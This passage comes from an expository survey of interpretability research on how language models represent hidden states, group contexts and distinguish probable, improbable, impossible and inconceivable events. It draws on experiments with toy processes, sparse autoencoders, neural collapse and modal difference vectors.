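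A flexible enough fit can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several checks. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each hidden state was paired with the belief for a different input, the fitted points collapsed into the middle of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training and was more accurate when the network's loss was lower.

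In Mess3, however, different beliefs always give different forecasts for the next letter, so the fractal could simply reflect the forecasts. Shai and colleagues also tested a process that emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can reach 36 beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-digit forecasts accounted for only 31%. The network was therefore keeping distinctions between beliefs that made no difference to its next prediction.

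These distinctions showed up in full only when the researchers combined the hidden states from all layers. The last layer did not contain them, which makes sense because it only has to produce the next token.

A model has reason to keep track of distinctions that don't affect the next word, because they may matter later. After "Last night a hurricane hit the town and", the most likely next word may be "the" whether or not the town is badly damaged, but the damage affects the sentences that follow. This argument is only suggestive for a transformer, which can use attention to look at the earlier tokens again and so could in principle work out the belief afresh whenever it needed it. Someone has also built a transformer by hand that solves the second process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Training therefore tends to produce the geometry, but a model can predict well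 without it.

### Does the network use the beliefs?

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs they found, or whether it computes them by anything like the update rule. Two later studies address these questions.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, intervened on the original Mess3 network. They changed its last hidden state so that the linear map would read a different belief, then checked whether the forecast for the next letter changed to match. With a map from ordinary regression, almost nothing happened. The problem lies in how regression assigns weights. If we describe the hidden states by independent directions, the weight on each direction is

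w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is zero in ordinary regression. A direction along which the hidden states barely vary has a tiny denominator, so a faint correlation with the belief can give it an enormous weight. In the Mess3 network, one such direction carried 91.5% of the total squared weight, and the network did not use it.

A positive λ, as in ridge regression, stops the denominator from becoming so small. The researchers chose the λ for which interventions worked best. The map's squared error in reading the beliefs was then about 42 times as large, and the triangle it produced was visibly distorted. But changing the hidden state along the map's directions shifted the output mostly as the theory predicted. The squared error of the shifted forecasts fell from 0.214 to 0.002.

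So the network does use a version of the fractal, but a rougher one than the sharpest picture showed. But in Mess3 the belief and the next-letter forecast determine each other, so changing one just before the output also changes the other. The experiment therefore can't show that the network uses beliefs for anything beyond predicting the next letter.

The update rule processes a text one token at a time, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel in a fixed number of layers. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) modified the equations for optimal prediction to fit what attention can compute. The modified equations predicted both the attention patterns and the shapes of the intermediate representations in small trained transformers. This is evidence that these networks approximate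 the token-by-token update with a computation that attention can do in parallel.

### English has no known hidden process

All of this depends on knowing the process that generated the text. No one can write down such a process for English, so there is no correct belief for a regression to predict from a language model's hidden states.

Shai and colleagues reply that any collection of token sequences can be described as the output of a hidden Markov process, if we allow infinitely many states and rules that change over time. That is true, but it doesn't help much with Peter's town, because a description that fits every possible language makes no specific prediction about English. Its states also aren't facts about the world as such. In the simplest version, two situations count as different states only if they lead to different later text, so "storm-struck" would be a state, or part of one,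 only to the extent that people write differently about struck towns.

Another problem is that the number of possible hidden states grows quickly with the number of things to track. If two towns can each be damaged or intact, there are four combinations, and ten towns have 1,024. Shai and colleagues accept that the beliefs needed for natural language would have far more dimensions than the residual stream. If language models represent these beliefs at all, they must compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify what information the compression keeps.

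Ray and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, offer a more specific answer. Training text comes from many sources, such as forum users and instruction manuals, and the source usually stays the same throughout a document. An opening like "Do not make" could come from any of them. A good predictor should therefore have beliefs about both which source produced the text and the hidden state of each source. The theory predicts that beliefs about a source's hidden state will shrink towards zero when the text has made that source unlikely.

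A four-layer transformer was trained on sequences from two versions of Mess3, with each sequence coming entirely from one version. A linear map recovered the combined beliefs with an R² of about 0.985 on new sequences. The R² was about 0.45 for an untrained network, presumably because even random weights preserve much information about recent tokens. The data are closer to real text in one respect, but both sources are still artificial.

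### Planting a latent variable in ordinary-looking text

Another way to avoid the objection is to add one known latent variable to otherwise natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents, and influenced its choice of words by adding one of eight unrelated directions to its residual stream at every token. Jerpelea selected the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at any one token.

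The eight directions served as hidden states arranged in a ring. At each token, the process kept the same direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so it stayed with each direction for about 20 tokens on average. The text looks like slightly garbled web writing, such as "As L3 urea writes, the game". Since Jerpelea could calculate how probable each token was under each direction, the update rule gave the correct belief about the current direction after every token.

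Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on these documents alone. A ridge regression on its best layer recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state with the highest recovered probability was the true one 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer with full knowledge of Gemma and the ring would have been right 76.2% of the time, and random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time. These results are much weaker than those for the toy languages, but the task is harder because each token provides only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state. A shift of 0.1 in the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by about 1.1, whereas "roofless" in the invented example multiplied them by 20.

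To test how much of this result reflects belief updating, Jerpelea trained a comparison network on text with the same eight directions, but in which the process jumped to any of the other seven at random. This network still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the ring documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words, and only the remaining 0.08 of R² seems to come from having learned which state tends to follow which. The two networks also did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where the order of the ring is no help, which supports this interpretation.

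Jerpelea also looked at how the network arranged the eight states. The average hidden states for the eight formed a neat ring, but this was misleading because, just after a switch, the hidden state may still carry traces of the previous direction. That direction is always a neighbour, so the traces alone would pull neighbours together. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main axes of variation. A targeted search did find a plane in which the states lay roughly on a circle, accounting for 38% of the variation between them. Of all 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted best, though it did not stand out in the comparison network.

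The experiment shows that a transformer can pick up a faint latent variable from text that also has all the other patterns of natural language. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so we don't know whether the network used the beliefs. The variable was also added artificially, so the experiment doesn't show what models do with the latent variables already in English.

### Looking for belief states in existing models

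A search for natural latent variables has no known correct answer to check against. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) attempted such a search in Gemma-2-9B, using ordinary web text. It looked for groups of sparse autoencoder directions that together fill a triangle, or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs about a few hidden states would, and found 13 promising groups.

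A triangle alone is weak evidence that the model represents a mixture of possibilities, because it could also arise if each direction responded to its own kind of context. Levinson therefore tested whether position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single direction did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

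Interventions gave weaker results. Levinson pushed the model's hidden states towards a chosen corner and had a second language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. The best group scored 0.419, but one of the random groups scored 0.358. The best group was also the only one with support from both tests, and its corners seem to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person writing. Even for that group, the judge could not reliably recognise unaltered second-person text. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The 13 groups concern grammar, style and how specifically a text refers to things, and none resembles a belief about whether a town is damaged.

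A third approach still uses a known process but puts sequences from it in the prompt of a model already trained on ordinary text, as in Balcells and colleagues' *Large language models develop belief state geometry in-context* (2026). According to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Balcells and colleagues found that open language models reconstruct the belief geometry from the context and use it causally. The models also maintained parts of the belief that have no effect on the next token. No one trained these models on the process, so their ability to form such beliefs must have come from their general training, even if the sequences are nothing like English.

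Later training can affect whether a model keeps using a belief. Li and colleagues built small artificial worlds whose hidden state had two parts, and further training rewarded the network only for answers that depended on the first part. After fine-tuning on example answers, the portion of the second part that affects next-token prediction was 98% as easy to read from the network's activations as before, but its influence on the network's answers had dropped to 15% of the original level. In some other forms of training, a penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved that influence. A probe on a fine-tuned assistant could therefore find information about a town even if that information no longer has much effect on what the assistant writes.

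### Representations that models form but don't use

The most direct evidence of a gap between what a model represents and what it uses comes from prompts that give familiar words new relations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words on the points of a grid and had a model read the sequence of words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring points. After enough steps, the model's hidden states for the words reflected the grid, with neighbouring words closer together.

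Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models could use such a map. They gave OLMo-2-13b and three sizes of Gemma 3 walks through grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. When the walk appeared as the start of the model's own response, the models reliably continued it with a valid neighbour. They struggled when the same walk appeared in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, even though only a few formatting tokens and a short instruction separated the walk from the answer. The hidden states reflected the map about equally well in both cases.

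In a harder task, the models were given a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid. They then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 16-word grid, accuracy reached about 40% for rules of one or two steps, and most other results were worse. For one-step rules on a grid, a model could score about 30% by choosing any word that had followed the given one in the walk.

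When the researchers listed the coordinates of every word in the prompt, accuracy rose substantially, to over 75% for some models on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The problem may lie in the hidden states, which reflected the map less faithfully when the words came up again in the examples than during the walk. Some of the information was therefore missing by the time the models needed it.

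Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when given the coordinates. The models in the study are no longer current, and newer ones may do better, but the contrast between using given coordinates and inferring them does not depend on the exact scores.

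These results are consistent with those of Balcells and colleagues if models use such representations mainly to continue the sequence, the task that produced them. Answering the question about Peter's town requires more flexibility, since a model has to read a story and then use what it believes about the town. But "hurricane" and "town" keep their ordinary meanings, and the weights already encode their links to damage, whereas models had to learn all the relevant relations among the grid words from the prompt. A closer parallel would be a story in which the storm has an invented name and only the text establishes what such storms do.

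## How training groups contexts that never repeat

A model has almost certainly never seen the words "Last night a hurricane hit the town where Peter lives, and this morning its only school is", so it has to predict the next word from similar texts it has seen.

New text normally contains long sequences that are absent from a model's training data. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens, for sequences from text that people wrote after it was compiled. Only 5% of the two-token sequences were missing from the Pile, but 98% of the ten-token sequences were, as were practically all of the 100-token sequences.

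Looking up the last few words doesn't solve the problem. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a program that finds the longest run of text before the missing word that also occurs in the Pile, and predicts from what followed it there. The typical match was only six tokens long. The program still got 47% of next tokens right, mostly because so much of language consists of common phrases and names. But in the example, the last six words, "this morning its only school is", don't mention the hurricane.

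### Contexts with the same next words

The classical solution is to treat contexts as similar if similar words follow them. An early example is word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting which words occur near it. Words with similar neighbours, such as "hurricane" and "cyclone", end up with similar lists.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out a version of this idea for models that predict the next word. They start from a table with a row for each word z and a column for each context j. The entry S(z, j) is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text, and 0 if it never does. They then subtract each column's average:

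S̃(z, j) = S(z, j) − nⱼ / V

Here nⱼ is the number of different words that follow context j, and V is the size of the vocabulary. In an invented example with four words, each context has two possible continuations:

| Next word | After the hurricane, the town was | After the cyclone, the town was | After the match, the town was | During the carnival, the town was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| damaged | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
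| flooded | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| noisy | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| festive | −½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

We can compare two columns by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The hurricane column has a cosine of 1 with the cyclone column, 0 with the match column and −1 with the carnival column. According to the theory, the model's final hidden states have approximately the same cosines after long training. It doesn't matter if "damaged" follows the hurricane 90% of the time and the cyclone only 60%, because a separate part of the hidden state encodes the frequencies.

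The theory's predictions closely matched the similarities between hidden states in a four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) shows how categories can emerge from the same table. The paper uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent patterns and ranks them by strength. For sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. In a simplified version of training, a pattern of strength σ appears at a time proportional to 1/σ, so a model learns broad distinctions first. A small transformer learned them in this order too. It could tell plants from animals after 20 passes through the data, but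 learned which organisms live in water only between passes 40 and 200.

With more natural text, single patterns were hard to interpret, but combinations of five to seven picked out groups such as months and past-tense verbs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found meaningful groups among the word vectors of GPT-2. The theory doesn't strictly apply to GPT-2, because it assumes each hidden state has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

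### When each context has only one next word

This explanation applies only to contexts that occur often enough to have several continuations, and most long contexts occur only once. Even among the short matches that Liu and colleagues found in the Pile, more than half had only one continuation.

If each context in the four-word example had only one next word, its column would contain one ¾ and three entries of −¼. Any two contexts with different next words would then have a cosine of −1/3. A hurricane context followed by "damaged" would be as far from a cyclone context followed by "flooded" as from a carnival context followed by "festive", so the columns would no longer show that the hurricane and cyclone contexts are similar.

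The theory of neural collapse makes the same prediction. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) described the phenomenon in image classifiers trained past the point where they labelled virtually every training image correctly. Images with the same label ended up with almost the same hidden state. The average states for different labels moved equally far apart, so the average for cars would be no closer to the average for trucks than to the average for dogs. With K labels, the cosine between any two averages was −1/(K − 1).

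Language models don't meet the usual conditions for collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four: few labels compared with the size of the hidden state, equally common labels, no ambiguity about the right label, and training until the loss is close to zero. Language has a large vocabulary, some words are far more common than others, the same opening can continue in several ways, and developers usually stop training after a few passes at most. Wu and Papyan still found that some signs of collapse grew stronger with model size and training across 230 small language models. The unmet conditions make full collapse unlikely in a large model, but the theory doesn't explain how training on unique contexts produces any grouping by meaning.

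### Grouping before collapse

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this question with three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input consists of a unique ID number, a colour and a shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". A transformer has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle", which combine two colours with four shapes. Each colour and shape has three variants, and there are 800 samples. Because each ID number is unique, no input occurs with two different labels. The loss also treats the labels as unrelated, so it does not directly reward placing red circles closer to red squares than to blue squares.

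The researchers measured the similarity between the final hidden states of every pair of inputs, which gave them a table of 800 by 800 numbers. They then calculated how strongly this table correlated with two ideal tables, one based on shared attributes and one on labels alone:

| Pair of inputs | Shared attributes | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Two red circles | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle and red square | 1 | 0 |
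| Red circle and blue square | 0 | 0 |

Even a completely collapsed network would correlate fairly well with the first table, so a high correlation isn't enough to show grouping by meaning. The two ideal tables have a correlation of about 0.71 because inputs with the same label always share both attributes. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels and found the same rise and fall.

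After 30 passes through the data, the hidden states of the largest network clearly reflected how many attributes inputs shared. In some networks, the correlation with the attribute table peaked close to 1. Over 10,000 passes, the grouping by attribute weakened and the networks moved towards the label table. Larger networks showed both the early grouping and the later collapse more strongly, so a shortage of space can't explain why the networks grouped inputs by attribute.

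The second language has simple sentences in which the categories of the subject and verb together determine the category of the object, much as "The cat devoured the" makes "tuna" more likely than "cookie" in English. Some of its verb categories are much more common than others, as in real language. In the third language, brackets mark a tree structure, and the word that determines the category of the last word depends on the tree rather than on a fixed position. Grouping by category again appeared early and then weakened. In the tree language it peaked later and never quite disappeared, especially in networks with small hidden states.

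### Why the grouping comes and goes

The usual mathematical model of neural collapse treats the hidden state of each context as a set of numbers that training can adjust freely. It leaves out the words in the context, so it can't explain why contexts with similar words would get similar hidden states. Zhao and colleagues modified the model by giving each input feature its own vector, so all contexts that contain "red" share the vector for "red". Their model adds up the vectors in a context, scales the sum to length 1, and uses the result to score the labels.

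If the scores start out nearly equal, the first training step changes the sum for a context with label k roughly in proportion to

wₖ + m Σₗ s(k, l) wₗ

Here wₗ is the direction that favours label l, m is the number of samples per label, and s(k, l) is the number of attributes that labels k and l share. With five samples per label, as in one of the simulations, a red circle moves 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 units towards "red circle", 5 towards "red square" and 0 towards "blue square". A red square also moves 5 units towards "red circle". The two become similar because training on either one changes the vector for "red", which both use.

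The later collapse is possible because each ID number belongs to one sample, so training can adjust that sample without affecting the others. The model always scales the sum to length 1, so it can't reduce its loss by making its vectors longer. The loss reaches its minimum only when each context points exactly towards its own label and those directions are equally far apart. Without the scaling, the grouping by attribute would remain. The proof of the early grouping covers only one training step, and the proof of collapse assumes that training finds the best solution. The model also ignores word order, so it represents "the hurricane missed Peter's town and hit Maria's" the same way as the reverse.

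### From toy languages to large models

Parts of contexts repeat in the colour-and-shape language, even though whole contexts never do. If the variants are about equally common, "dark red" occurs in roughly 130 samples, and it leads to the same four labels as "light red". A network can learn from what follows them that the two are alike. Likewise, "hurricane" and "cyclone" appear in many different sentences, and a model can learn from all of them. The classical explanation may therefore still work for parts of contexts when it fails for whole ones.

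Large models may keep their grouping by meaning because training stops before they collapse, but the experiments don't establish this. The toy networks trained on the same data up to 10,000 times, whereas a large model trains on most of its text once or a few times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when the data are always new. The toy networks also made only one prediction per sample, whereas a large model predicts every word of a document. The first few words have short contexts that do repeat, and these might help the model form groups that it later uses for longer contexts.

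The researchers measured similarity only between training inputs, but a sentence about Peter's town is new. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that image classifiers can collapse on their training images without doing so on new ones. In some settings, more collapse in training went with worse performance on new images. In Wu and Papyan's language models, more collapse tended to go with better performance on new text, so we can't infer from the degree of collapse alone how well a model will handle new sentences.

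### Phases in real training runs

Evidence from ordinary text comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined over 1,400 saved versions of language models from different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights, and some weren't transformers. The researchers recorded the probability that each version gave to words in sentences that were not in its training data, then tried to predict this probability from three measures:

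- how common the word is overall
- how likely it is given the four words before it, according to counts in a training collection
- how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words, according to word vectors from a separate program

At first, the models' predictions mostly followed overall word frequency, and similarity in meaning also began to affect them. Next, the influence of frequency fell and that of five-word sequences rose. After that, the changes slowed. The order was the same in all the models, although the timing differed. Similarity in meaning kept affecting predictions throughout training, even after the researchers accounted for word frequency and five-word sequences.

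The three measures together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log probabilities when word frequency had its greatest influence. This share later fell, most in the largest models, but never below half. Those models were also improving on standard tests by then, which suggests they had begun to use more complex information.

A model that is sensitive to related words might have learned only the simple rule that "hurricane" means damage, whether or not the storm hit Peter's town. The study measured outputs, not hidden states, so it can't show whether the models formed groups like those in the toy languages. It also doesn't show that they calculate similarity to predict words.

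### Comparing texts that differ in one respect

To infer consequences, and not just which words are related, a model must learn which differences between contexts matter. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models learn causal structure by a version of the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill made famous. For example, to find out which switch controls a light, we flip one and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch makes a difference to it.

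In Pietsch's account, the words so far play the part of the switches and the next word that of the light. Consider three training texts:

- The hurricane hit the town on Monday. By morning the school was damaged.
- The hurricane missed the town on Monday. By morning the school was open.
- The hurricane hit the town on Tuesday. By morning the school was damaged.

Suppose the first two texts are equally common and a model treats "hit" and "missed" the same. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.69, which it gets by giving "damaged" and "open" a probability of 0.5 each. A model that distinguishes "hit" from "missed" can bring the loss close to 0. A model that linked the damage to Monday instead would do badly on the third text. Training therefore favours models that respond to "hit" and ignore the day.

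The argument also works for probabilities. If "damaged" follows in a share y of cases and the model gives it probability x, the average loss is

−y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x)

This is smallest when x = y. A word then makes a difference if changing it changes the probabilities of what comes next. This criterion suits defeasible inferences, such as the one from "hurricane" to "damage".

### Does variation separate causes from correlates?

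Pietsch thinks that, with enough variation in the training text, a model learns to ignore details it doesn't need for a prediction. For example, rain makes streets wet, and people in raincoats are common on wet streets. If a model can predict a wet street perfectly from rain, relying on raincoats as well would only add errors, so training should teach it to ignore them.

This works when the text mentions the rain, but texts often leave out the cause. Suppose a hurricane hits and damages 100 of 1,000 towns, and the other 900 suffer no damage. People board up their windows in 90 of the towns that are hit and in 45 of the others (these numbers are invented). Among towns with boarded windows, 90 out of 135 are damaged, or 67%. Among the rest, 10 out of 865 are damaged, or about 1%. If a report mentions the boards but not whether the storm arrived, a model that doesn't use them will have a higher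 loss than one that does. Training therefore favors using the boards as evidence of damage, although they don't cause it. These figures alone don't show that taking the boards down would fail to protect a town.

Reports also don't always mention events in the order they happened. After "The roofs were gone. The town had been hit by a", the word "hurricane" is likely, and replacing "gone" with "intact" would make it less likely. The missing roofs affect which word is likely to come next, but they didn't cause the hurricane.

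The method of difference requires everything else that matters to stay the same, which Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition. Someone testing light switches can ensure this, but a collection of texts is not a controlled experiment. Pietsch assumes that the preceding words usually contain enough information to determine the next word's probabilities, and argues that the success of language models justifies the assumption. But a model that relied on dependable signs, such as boarded windows, would also predict well, so predicting well doesn't show that a model has found the causes.

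Pietsch accepts that comparisons can't separate words that always occur together. If every report of a hurricane mentioned both wind and flooding, a reader couldn't tell from the texts alone which one destroyed the school. He suggests that a network's limited space pushes it towards simpler explanations, but the simplest explanation isn't necessarily the causal one.

Text has an advantage over a table of events because people write down their causal conclusions. A text can state that boards protect windows, or that a town stayed safe because the storm turned away. Variation can also help when the texts mention the relevant facts, as in reports of towns that boarded up before a storm that never came.

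Two texts that differ in exactly one word are rare, so a model must also be able to compare texts that express the same thing differently. Pietsch relies on the similarity between word vectors, which would let a model treat "hit" and "struck" as nearly the same circumstance. His argument depends on the kind of grouping that the toy networks developed. He supports it by analysing the training procedure and the design of transformers, but he does not test what a trained model has learned. One test would be to tell a model that the hurricane missed Peter's town and then add that everyone had boarded up their windows. If the added sentence made the model give "damaged" a much higher probability, the model would not have separated the cause from its correlate.

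## Telling likely events from unlikely and impossible ones

The hurricane inference starts with what hurricanes usually do. They often tear off roofs, occasionally leave a town untouched, and never repair a school. A model should also distinguish unlikely outcomes from impossible ones, because only the unlikely ones may turn out to be true given more facts.

### Comparing the probabilities of two sentences

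The simplest test compares the probabilities a model gives to two similar sentences. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, ran this test on five models, the largest of which, MPT, has 30 billion weights. In 128 pairs of sentences, swapping the nouns usually made a possible event impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129 pairs, the swap made a likely event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model got a pair right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher score. People also rated the plausibility of each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers scored their average ratings in the same way.

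The models got between 93% and 98% of the possible–impossible pairs right, but only 74% to 84% of the likely–unlikely ones. Humans scored 100% and 95%.

The first group always paired a person or animal with an object, which might have made it easier. Kauf and colleagues therefore tried sentences such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where the second event is unusual but possible. The models scored 86% to 93%, lower than for impossible events, while people scored 99%. On 38 pairs that people found completely clear, such as "The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reverse, the models scored 79% to 89%.

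One explanation is that verbs restrict their subjects and objects. Buyers, for example, are people or organisations, and texts contain so few exceptions that even a small model can learn the rule. Small models did do well on the impossible events, whereas scores on the unlikely ones rose steadily with size. Another explanation is reporting bias. People tend to write about events because they are unusual, so unlikely events make up a larger share of text than of real life. The same bias could affect what models learn about hurricanes, since a storm that flattens a town gets far more coverage than one that breaks a few branches.

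### What else affects a sentence's probability

A sentence's probability depends on all its tokens, including those that have little to do with how plausible the event is. Suppose a model gives "The gale unroofed the vicarage" a log probability of −45 and "The hurricane repaired the town" one of −32. The second sentence describes something impossible, but it would be e¹³, or about 440,000, times as probable because its words are more common.

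Swapping the nouns in a sentence keeps the words the same, so their overall frequency can't explain why one version scores higher than the other. The models' scores for the two versions were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. In the human ratings of the possible–impossible pairs, the correlation was −0.29. The models' scores therefore depended heavily on which words were in the sentence, and less on who did what to whom.

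Rewording also affected the models more than it affected people. People gave nearly the same ratings to "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", with a correlation of 0.90 across such pairs. For the models, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.56. The models were much more consistent when a sentence only changed from active to passive.

A word's relation to the rest of the sentence can even reverse the result. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 models that had not been fine-tuned. They used sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" with five kinds of ending. A doctor is the typical discoverer, while a patient or a guest is unlikely but possible. Medication and stamps can't discover anything, but medication is related to the topic. The table shows how often two of the models gave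 the possible sentence the higher probability, over 154 pairs of each kind:

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 100% |
| patient | stamp | 97% | 97% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 73% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 75% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17% |

None of the 35 models beat the 50% expected from guessing in the last comparison, and size didn't help. In a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, scores on the other comparisons generally rose during training, but scores on this one never rose above chance.

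A word's relatedness to its context is usually a good guide to whether it comes next, which would explain why models learn to rely on it. It fails in a sentence such as "After the hurricane, people were sweeping up the", where it favors "wind", which makes no sense, over "confetti", which is odd but possible.

A model can make these errors even if it encodes which events are plausible, because its output also reflects everything else that makes a word likely. Kauf and colleagues trained probes on the models' hidden states and could read plausibility from the middle and late layers. However, a probe trained on impossible events did worse on unlikely ones, so it had probably learned something narrower than plausibility.

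### Finding a direction for plausibility

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this information with a simpler method and a finer set of categories:

- Probable events are possible and commonplace, such as chilling a drink using ice.
- Improbable events are possible but not commonplace, such as chilling a drink using snow.
- Impossible events violate a law of nature, such as chilling a drink using fire.
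- Inconceivable events involve a basic error of meaning, such as chilling a drink using yesterday. No change in the laws of nature would make sense of them.

On this scheme, "The laptop bought the teacher" is inconceivable, although Kauf and colleagues call it impossible.

The researchers started with pairs of sentences that differ in category but little else. They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop, where the model has read the whole sentence. For each pair, they subtracted one hidden state from the other, and then averaged the differences:

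v = (1/n) Σ (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ is the hidden state of the more plausible sentence in a pair, r₋ is that of the less plausible one, and n is the number of pairs. v is a direction in the space of hidden states, which the researchers call a modal difference vector. They calculated one for each of the six pairings of the four categories. For each pairing, they chose the layer that worked best on sentence pairs left out of the average.

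To classify a new pair of sentences, they multiplied each sentence's hidden state by v, number by number, and added up the products. They labeled the sentence with the higher total as more plausible.

An invented example with only two numbers per hidden state shows why averaging helps. Suppose the drink chilled with ice gives (4, 1) and the one chilled with fire gives (1, 2), a difference of (3, −1). A cake baked in an oven gives (6, 5) and one baked in a freezer gives (5, 4), a difference of (1, 1). The average difference is (2, 0). The differences in the second number depended on the particular words and cancelled out, while the first number was higher for the possible event both times. Now suppose "A hurricane damaged the school" gives (3, 4) and "A hurricane repaired the school" gives (2, 9). Multiplying each by the average difference, number by number, and adding the results gives totals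 of 6 and 4, so the method picks the first sentence.

Unlike the regression maps in the Mess3 experiments, an average of differences doesn't give extra weight to directions in which the hidden states barely vary. It can still reflect any other consistent difference between the two groups of sentences, so the choice of test sentences matters.

### Testing the directions on other sentences

Lepori and colleagues tested the directions from one dataset on three others. The impossible sentences in the first dataset broke laws of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, while the new ones included biological impossibilities, such as a baby about to be born with two wings. The inconceivable sentences in the first dataset misused abstract nouns, as in baking a cake "inside a sigh", while the new ones gave objects roles that only people or animals can fill.

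Two of the datasets also contained sentences that could mislead a model. One had pairs with the same words in a different order, as in the example of the teacher and the laptop. The other used the kind of misleading word that caused errors when sentences were judged by probability, such as "microscope" in a sentence where a microscope, rather than a traveller, funds scientific research.

For comparison, the researchers also classified the same pairs using the probability of each sentence, random directions, or principal components, which are the directions in which a model's hidden states vary most on ordinary Wikipedia text. The method for finding principal components doesn't use plausibility, though one might happen to separate plausible from implausible sentences.

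The eleven models came from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In the five with at least 2 billion weights, the modal difference vectors matched or beat probability on every distinction tested, sometimes by a wide margin. The vectors were reliable both when word order changed and when sentences contained related words. Probability also worked when word order changed, but related words made it unreliable, as in the study by Michaelov and colleagues. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, the vectors separated even improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy.

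Gemma-2-9B was one of these five models, even though it gave the possible sentence the higher probability only 17% of the time in the hardest comparison. Its hidden states therefore seem to contain a distinction that its probabilities obscure.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers used labelled examples to find the directions, while sentence probability needs no labels. But the labelled sentences were different from the test sentences and often contained a different kind of error, so the directions can't simply reflect memorised answers. Results were mixed in the six smaller models, where sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

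### Broad distinctions come first

Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions appeared in a consistent order across models of different sizes, successive layers of the larger models, and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during training. The first distinction was between inconceivable events and all others, followed by probable and impossible events, then probable and improbable, and finally improbable and impossible. Small networks trained on simple sentences also learned broad categories before narrow ones, as the theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis predicts.

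Children also find it hard to tell improbable events from impossible ones. Any learner may struggle with a distinction if the evidence for it is subtle, so this shared difficulty doesn't show that models and children learn in the same way.

The most important distinction in the hurricane example is between probable and improbable events. The claim that a coastal town escaped undamaged makes sense and could be true, but it is unlikely. A model that could only identify nonsense would have no basis for predicting that the town was damaged rather than intact.

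### Matching human disagreement

People don't always agree on how to classify an event. In an example from Brown University, some people might call cleaning the floor with a hat impossible, while others might call it unlikely.

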